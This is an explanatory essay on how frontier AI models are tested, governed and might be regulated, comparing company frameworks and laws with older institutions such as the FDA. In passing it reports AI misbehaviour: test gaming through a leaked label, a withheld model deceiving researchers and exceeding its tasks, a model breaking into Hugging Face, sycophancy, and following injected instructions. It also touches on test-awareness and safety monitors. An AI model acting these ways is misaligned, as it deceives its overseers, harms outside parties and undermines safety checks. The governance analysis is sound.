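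The explanation that fits best is that a body survives when influential people would quickly notice its absence. If the FDA's reviewers stopped work, companies could not launch new drugs, and industry fees pay for nearly half of the agency's budget. British members of parliament who want short briefings before debates would miss the parliamentary office within weeks. GAO's science team is also protected by being part of a large agency that Congress uses every day. By contrast, gene therapy researchers lost little when the old DNA committee stopped reviewing their trials, and most members of Congress in 1995 had never requested a study.

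This explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to find somebody who needed a body that survived and to judge the users of a closed one as weak. To test it fairly, researchers would have to measure use beforehand, for example by counting how many legislators had consulted each office in the past year, and then track which offices lasted. Nobody seems to have done this across countries.

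Eight cases are too few to show why some bodies survived and others closed. They come from four countries with different kinds of legislature, and several features tend to occur together. The FDA, for instance, has legal power, paying users and a large budget, so its survival cannot show which of them matters. The closures also differed greatly. Other bodies took over tasks from the genome working group and the DNA committee, the Danish staff kept working under another owner, and only the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment left most of the body's work undone for years.

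## How frontier AI models are assessed before release

A company that develops a frontier AI model usually decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release. No American regulator has to approve it first, unlike a new drug, which needs FDA approval. The company runs most of the tests, invites outsiders to run others, and publishes results in a document called a system card. A planned release normally triggers this process. In 2026 OpenAI also began requiring some tests before its own staff could use a new model widely.

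### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for models that could cause severe harm. The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High may be sold only with safeguards that make the risk small enough. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

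In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model it had placed there, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

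An incident in July had just shown why the rule about development was useful. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability. The assessment had harmed an outside company before there was any release to approve. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any training run of this kind.

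OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four internal tests of whether a model reaches the High level in biology. One has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the warning line at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert who outscores four-fifths of other experts, and Astra scored 56 percent. Astra crossed the warning line on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High.

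One of those three results depends on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra declined to answer many questions on a test where the warning line was 80 percent. It scored 63 percent if refusals counted as wrong and 90 percent if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. But the better a company trains its model to refuse, the less such a test shows about what the model knows.

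In cybersecurity, Astra got a perfect score on a public test built from known software flaws. It may have memorized some of them from its training data, so OpenAI wrote a new version using flaws that became public only after that data was collected. Experts also tested the model on real software and were not allowed to give it hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The experts then found that their test copy lacked some of the protections in the version people use, and Astra took another 12 hours to produce a working attack on that version.

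OpenAI chose both the tests and most of the pass marks. It admits that setting a threshold is difficult for some of the newer biology tests, where it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired an older test partly because some early versions of the model had used a label left in the test files to determine how many answers were correct.

Other tests measured the model's behaviour. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work with the default user instructions, Astra caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for Sol. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results are weaker evidence than they seem. Six days after the release,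 OpenAI added a warning to the card that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable outside that test. Drug regulators face the same problem when none of the 3,000 patients in a trial is injured, because the drug may still injure others.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had set different tasks and reported successes against hardened software, and OpenAI acted on this more worrying result.

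SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the model's knowledge and safeguards. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The British government's AI Security Institute had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent on tasks with many steps. The card contains OpenAI's summaries of this work.

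**Safeguards.** Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking requests designed to trick it, up from 59 percent for Sol. Separate programs scan conversations for dangerous content and can block a reply. Another system monitors for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. Security workers who prove their identity can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. When asked to build a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check how serious a flaw is, Daybreak Blue complied fully 92 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for the ordinary version.

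OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's managers, reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leadership, which then decided. A committee of the board oversees the process. No one outside the company had to approve the decision. OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release, so the public could not comment on a draft, whereas it usually could comment on a draft environmental impact statement.

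The card contains far more numbers than the impact statements that Paul Culhane audited, but nearly all of them are descriptions of what the model did in a test rather than forecasts. The replayed coding tasks are an exception. OpenAI ran them to predict how often Astra would misbehave inside the company, and it could check that prediction.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Developers can change the frameworks they write for themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

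Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. Under the new policy, though, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Since April, a trust separate from its management can ask for such a review and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic).

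OpenAI has a similar escape clause, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Since 2025 it has been able to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but it means that the promises weaken as competition increases, which is when people would most want to rely on them.

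### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

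This is still not approval regulation, because a company may start selling a model without waiting for the Commission's consent. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they send the Commission a safety report on each model. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

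OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Leaded petrol would not have met that definition, because its damage built up over decades rather than in a single incident.

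The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have agreements with developers to test models before release. Neither can stop a release, and both depend on the developers for access to the models and time to test them.

At the federal level, the United States relies on a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that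 the White House was considering making the terms binding.

The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is also in a weak position to deliver bad news, like the consultants who write impact statements for a project's sponsor.

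| Arrangement | Trigger | Assessor | Power to stop a model | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Planned release; sometimes internal use | The developer and testers it invites | The company's leadership | The company's own monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Amount of computing used in training | The developer; the Commission may run its own tests | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Reports of serious incidents |
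| California's Act | New model from a large developer | The developer | None | Reports of critical incidents |
| British and American institutes | Agreement with the developer | Government staff | None | No general duty |
| White House accord | The company's promise | An auditor the company hires | None | Review by board members |

### Three decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it was so good at hacking. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Outside evidence supported the concern about the model's hacking ability. The British institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its small, weakly defended test network. In June the research group Epoch AI concluded that the jump in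 the model's ability to exploit flaws was real, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company's managers chose it themselves, and another company with the same test results could have sold the model. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders about two months. Nobody can say how many attacks that prevented, and organisations outside the programme had to wait for the tool. Restricting the most capable hacking models has since become normal. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI and Google also limit theirs to vetted users.

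OpenAI went further and withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

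This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a product it wanted to sell, but it is less useful for judging the tests themselves. Current laws call for public reports on models that companies release, so OpenAI did not have to publish the results for one it shelved. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 would have done serious harm or the alarm was false, and as with the thicker refrigerator seals, there is no release to compare with.

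The third case is a release that went wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised their poor ideas. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

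The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user response, and later described this as the wrong call.

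The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. A larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The only warning was the testers' unease, which was too vague to outweigh uniformly favourable figures. OpenAI later added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even without a clear measurement.

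David Collingridge recommended keeping mistakes easy to correct, and this one was. GPT-4o ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could restore the old version for everyone within days. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't do this because other people may already have copies.

### Harms that the tests cover and harms they miss

Developers test most thoroughly for dangerous capabilities that they can define in advance. Help with a pathogen or an attack on a browser involves known steps, so experts can write questions about them and a laboratory can get an answer in days. These harms are also severe enough for a company to accept a delay. OpenAI's tests for them have thresholds and several kinds of outside check, and one result changed Astra's release.

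Tests for emotional dependence are much weaker. For Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations with users who were becoming emotionally reliant on the model and counted how many of its replies broke company policy. Fewer of Astra's replies did so than Sol's. This doesn't show whether people become dependent, because someone could spend every evening with a chatbot whose replies all comply with the policy. Researchers would have to follow people for months to detect that.

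In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported on a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial still shows that such studies are possible, though four weeks is a long time for a company that releases models as often as OpenAI, which launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models within three weeks of each other.

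Popularity can also make a model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

OpenAI's framework doesn't track effects on jobs, but the company does measure how well models do professional work. Its GDPval test, introduced in 2025, compares their output with that of experts in 44 occupations. A high score shows that a model could do some of an accountant's tasks. Whether accountants then lose their jobs depends on how employers use the model, how much more accounting work people want at a lower price, and what the next model can do. A release test can't settle these questions. For much the same reasons, the Office of Technology Assessment was unsure in 1981 how computers would affect employment.

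The effects of wide adoption are even harder to assess, because they come from many models and users at once, while a system card covers one model or a small family. OpenAI has begun to test what happens when agents working for different people encounter each other. In one test, agents found a message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed them 52 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI says these tests are still in development and leave out some behaviour it has already noticed internally. Nobody has a comparable test for what happens to a school system or a labour market when most people in it use such agents, and most of those uses don't exist yet when a model is released.

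### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, AI developers can watch their products far more closely than drug companies can. OpenAI's monitoring programs read Astra's reasoning and actions as it works with tools, and can pause a conversation when they detect a serious problem. By November 2026 the company was monitoring most internal and external use of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also suspends accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, and has a team that responds to newly discovered jailbreaks.

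The program that checks whether Astra is exceeding its instructions runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can be over before the program reacts. OpenAI warns that it may also miss some harmful actions. The program does not cover one of the company's interfaces for software developers. It checks only the conversation, so if a user acts on bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, the record may not show it.

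Users' conversations with a model after release can reveal problems that no release test measured. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. The company then made emotional reliance part of its standard tests for new models. Most of the older institutions lacked this kind of follow-up, but OpenAI chose what to look for and what to publish. Outside researchers can't search the conversations the way FDA staff can search insurance claims through Sentinel.

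Legal duties to report are much narrower. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The public can also report incidents. But only events such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone count as critical safety incidents, so the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably not have qualified. The European rules cover more, including serious harm to a person's health, but someone must first connect the harm to a model. From 2027, the Californian office is due to publish yearly summaries of the reports it receives.

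## Proposals to apply the older practices to frontier AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for something like the FDA. People have since proposed adapting most of the other older practices, but they argue most about approval, because it would let someone outside the company refuse permission.

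### An approval agency

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out what an FDA-style agency for AI would need to work. They define approval regulation as required tests combined with a veto. The veto gives a company a reason to run tests the way the regulator instructs, because it can't sell the product otherwise, and the results give the regulator evidence for its decision. The veto also affects how a company behaves between applications. A drug maker earns most from its newest drugs, so it has good reason not to antagonize the people who will review the next one. That incentive should be at least as strong for an AI developer that plans another release within months.

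The first difficulty in approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs is defining the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so regulators can pool reports from thousands of patients. A model changes whenever somebody fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples) or connects it to other software. Suppose an agency approves a model as a general assistant, and a small firm then fine-tunes it to screen job applicants and connects it to email so that it can reject them. If the agency treats the result as a new product, it will have an enormous number of variants to review, but if it doesn't, its approval will cover a system that nobody has tested.

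Carpenter and Ezell consider uncertainty about the harms a more serious problem. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have decades of data on how often and how badly. With AI, people may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Tests tend to cover what the testers have imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

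The rule of three works for drug trials only to the extent that the patients resemble later users. By that rule, three million harmless test conversations would put the upper bound on a model's rate of harm at one in a million conversations. But someone who wants to misuse the model will look for a kind of conversation that the testers did not try. Even if the bound held, a billion conversations could still include 1,000 harmful ones.

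AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks do not. A model that fails its tests can still do harm if thieves copy it, whereas a failed drug goes unused. A dangerous model in one country can also harm people in another, so common rules across countries matter more for AI than for medicines.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could detect it through the data centres, and the cost may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and using the results to develop standard tests. American drug law developed in a similar way. From 1906 the government could remove bad medicines from sale, but it had no veto over most new drugs until 1938. Carpenter and Ezell admit that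 under this gradual approach, the worst harms from AI might arrive before regulators had learned enough to prevent them.

Some of these conditions have improved since 2024. The main developers are well known and publish detailed tests, and the European Union has a working, if crude, definition of the models it regulates. Uncertainty about harms has not shrunk as much, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An approval agency could therefore do a reasonable job of assessing harms that experts can already describe, such as help with a known pathogen, but its approval would provide little evidence about other harms.

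The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives another reason for requiring approval before release: it forces companies to produce evidence. Before the FDA required trials, drug makers had little reason to find out whether their products worked. Large technology companies can treat fines as a routine cost, but no company can treat being kept off the market that way. The institute also wants evidence of benefits, because a regulator that sees only the risks can't tell whether they are worth taking. When the FDA reviewed older medicines, about 30 percent proved ineffective, which supports this argument.

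AI developers already publish far more test results than drug makers did before 1938, so an approval requirement would add less information than it did for drugs. It would mainly let someone other than the developer choose the tests and the pass marks. The institute thinks approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on, and it takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

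### The case against a gate

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The White House soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in response, argues that the FDA's delays have killed people. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that reached Americans in 1968, three years after Europeans, and that the FDA did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do more damage than delaying a drug, because so many parts of the economy would use the model.

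The objection is serious, but the comparison leaves out what people can use in the meantime. Many patients waiting for propranolol had nothing comparable to take, whereas a hospital waiting for a new AI model can keep using the previous one. In a three-month delay, the hospital would miss only three months of the new model's improvements. The loss is larger when the new model can do something important that the old one can't, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do. The essay suggests giving security workers early access in such cases, and an approval agency could allow that too.

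The essay also argues that approval would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays, and that requiring permission for a tool that generates speech may violate the First Amendment. No such scheme exists for frontier models, so no American court has ruled on one. A law that covered only dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, would probably be easier to defend than one that let officials judge a model's answers in general.

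### Amodei's plan and the House draft

Several companies that would need approval have asked for stricter rules. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic's framework would require independent tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The government could block or delay a release. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the evaluator in that plan could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

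*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan would let the government block training as well as releases, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

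That wait differs from a drug review because it restricts what the developer does with its own model and would apply even if the model never went on sale. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

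Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged the offer hopelessly small. He imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models after AI begins to drive its own improvement. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six of 90 days to about a year and a half. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because the company's researchers and older models would keep working. A 90-day wait would give outside testers time to do useful work, but 14 days might not. The British AI Security Institute ran out of time to finish some of its tests of Astra.

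David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", or rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. Large developers can spread the cost of audits over one family of models, but a business that builds many small custom models can't. In August Sacks had predicted that "a DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China carried on without such limits (Fortune (2026)).

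Anthropic's thresholds exempt small companies, which addresses much of the complaint about cost but leaves a gap in safety. VandeHei and Allen note that advocates of AI safety have long worried about small models that people can download and alter. A law that spares small developers probably can't also cover every dangerous model. Sacks and Karpf (2026) are right that Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf supports regulation but doubts that the company leading the race should set its terms. That doesn't mean the rules would be bad, and Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having people without a stake in any developer write the thresholds.

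The most detailed bill in Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is milder. This discussion draft, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, proposes national rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million would have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risks before or at release. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

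The draft's main innovation is the use of licensed auditors. A federal centre would license outside organisations as auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, and suspend auditors for poor work. The auditors would check whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The FDA weighs benefits against risks in much the same way, but under these disclosure rules the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Audits would happen twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), so a company could release several models between them.

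Licensed auditors would be more independent than those the companies choose under the White House accord. Another provision could weaken the system by barring any government from regulating a company's activities with information the company gives the centre. That is hard to reconcile with the centre's duty to refer problems to the Attorney General. The centre would receive up to $100 million a year and could charge developers fees, but the section that creates it would expire after three years.

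The draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and House Democrats rejected it within hours. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, and wanted to add rules on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By December Congress had passed no new law on frontier models. Democrats take control of both houses in January and may pass a bill, though Stanton, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), expects the White House to respond coolly.

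### Impact assessments for algorithms

An algorithmic impact assessment is a report on the likely effects of an automated system, which an organisation writes before using it. Advocates borrowed the idea from environmental law. The assessment usually covers one use, such as checking benefit claims for fraud, rather than the underlying general model. This makes the work much easier, because the assessor knows who will use the system, whom it will affect, and what happens to those people when it makes a mistake.

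Canada has required these assessments since April 2020. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about a person or business, it must complete a long questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. The Michigan system that wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud would probably have reached one of those two levels.

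Other governments have adopted parts of the idea. White House guidance from 2025 requires federal agencies to assess AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about benefits, though agencies can grant waivers. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies, including banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects of high-risk systems on people's rights. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. Members of the US Congress have repeatedly introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act that would cover large private companies, but Congress has not passed it.

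The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden published a register of about 300 automated tools in government. By then, departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The gap shows how little of the government's automation the assessments reach. It does not measure law-breaking, because the rule covers only certain decisions and exempts older systems, so many of the tools did not need an assessment.

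A related New York City law requires employers who use software to screen job applicants to publish a yearly outside audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply. American agencies have similar discretion in deciding whether a project's environmental effects are "significant".

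Nobody has good evidence on whether the assessments make automated decisions fairer. The best argument for them is that a department that must write down who could be hurt may notice an obvious mistake in time. Critics reply that officials will fill in the form and go ahead regardless, as they can under environmental law. A public register of every system, including those judged exempt, would at least let outsiders challenge the exemptions. Developers would also have to tell customers how their models work and how they fail, because a customer such as a benefits office can't find that out alone.

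This practice transfers well to particular uses of AI by governments and large employers, but not to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because no single organisation decides how they will use it.

### A research fund for ethics

In *An ELSI for AI* (2025), Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office in 2022, called for a programme like the one the Human Genome Project funded to study ethical, legal and social implications. Her article opens with recent harms, including a wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's conversations with a 16-year-old and a man who went to hospital after taking sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice. She notes that nobody has comprehensive figures on how often AI fails or how its failures compare with its successes. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) says her proposal puts the people affected at the centre of the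 work.

The missing figures are probably the best reason for such a fund. Guaranteed money would let researchers follow chatbot users for years, starting before a scandal and continuing after press coverage faded. The genome programme funded research on genetic discrimination in the same way, and its specialists were ready when legislators took an interest.

But the genome programme's 5 percent came from a public research budget, while private companies pay for most frontier AI. Congress could charge the companies instead. At the same rate, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on AI research would owe $50 million, more than twice what the genome programme receives. If the company gave out the money itself, it could avoid funding awkward subjects, as the genome institute's director did when he vetoed a book on the genetics of behaviour. A government agency could collect the money and let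 outside experts award the grants, though an agency that favours the industry might also influence which subjects get funded.

Researchers would need access to evidence as well as funding. Genome researchers could study patients, clinics and insurers without the project's permission, but developers hold the best records of how people use AI. A useful programme would need a legal right to study some of those records, with protection for users' privacy. It would also need somebody to turn the findings into policy, and the original programme never settled who should do that.

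### Advice to Congress

Congress must now choose among plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and its own members, and most of the people who can explain the technical details either work for a developer or campaign on the issue. A restored Office of Technology Assessment could compare the plans and explain where experts disagree. For example, it could estimate what a 90-day wait would cost, which tests could be finished in that time, and how many companies each threshold would cover. The 1972 Act allows the office's board to subpoena witnesses, so the office would not depend entirely on developers' goodwill.

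Such an office could not examine each new model before release and would have no power to block a release. Its full reports would often describe models that people had stopped using by the time they came out. It could publish short briefings, as the British parliamentary office does, and save long studies for questions that change slowly, such as who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. The US Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 report described computers that were soon obsolete, but its warnings about hidden data collection and biased software stayed relevant for decades.

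The House draft provides for some similar work, including detailed employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI, a forecasting competition and a report on policy options for workers. Forecasts with numbers and dates would improve on many of the old office's forecasts because people could check them.

### How long assessment takes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than three months apart, but *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of a typical model at 10 to 15 months. The table compares several procedures with two release rates, one new model every three months and one a year.

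| Procedure | Length | New models at the fast pace | New models at the slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait in Amodei's plan | 3 months | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary FDA review, after the trials | 10 months | about 3 | about 0.8 |
| Full report by the Office of Technology Assessment | 18 months | 6 | 1.5 |
| A three-year drug trial | 36 months | 12 | 3 |
| Average environmental impact statement, 2010–2017 | 54 months | 18 | 4.5 |

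Even at the slow pace, an 18-month study of a particular model would therefore be out of date before it was published. An impact statement would be further out of date.

The essay against an AI approval agency overstates the mismatch in timescales. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months a model stays in use, which sets development time against time on the market. Much of a drug's development is also spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond, whereas a model can answer thousands of test questions in a day. OpenAI's experts needed 41 hours in all to see Astra attack a protected web browser. Tests of known capabilities could therefore fit into a 90-day review.

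Faster computers do not shorten the assessment of harms that develop slowly in people or institutions. If a chatbot takes a year to make someone dependent, researchers need at least a year to observe it. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so to remain useful the study would have to cover a feature that successive models share, such as a tendency to flatter.

### What defeats a practice and what only changes it

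An approval system can still work when products change after release, but it has to be designed for updates. The FDA already requires drug makers to get approval for major changes to a product and to report minor ones. The House draft would similarly require a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires reassessing catastrophic risk. The hard part is deciding which changes count. The House rule, like California's incident reports, would probably have missed the GPT-4o update that made the model's responses flattering.

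A review required only before a model is sold would miss its use inside the company. Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so a model can affect the next one long before any customer sees it. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. The FDA already reviews a drug company's plans before the first human trial, and an AI law could require a similar review before a large training run or before wide internal use. Inspectors would need access to the company's computers to enforce this, since internal use is much easier to hide than a sale.

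Downloadable weights are a more fundamental problem because nobody can recall a published model, monitor all its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. This rules out most post-market surveillance and makes the decision to publish the last point of control. A regulator would therefore have to judge how the model would behave without safeguards, just as reviewers of engineered bacteria could no longer rely on laboratory containment once scientists wanted to spray the bacteria on crops. The House draft treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, which would require a new report but not permission.

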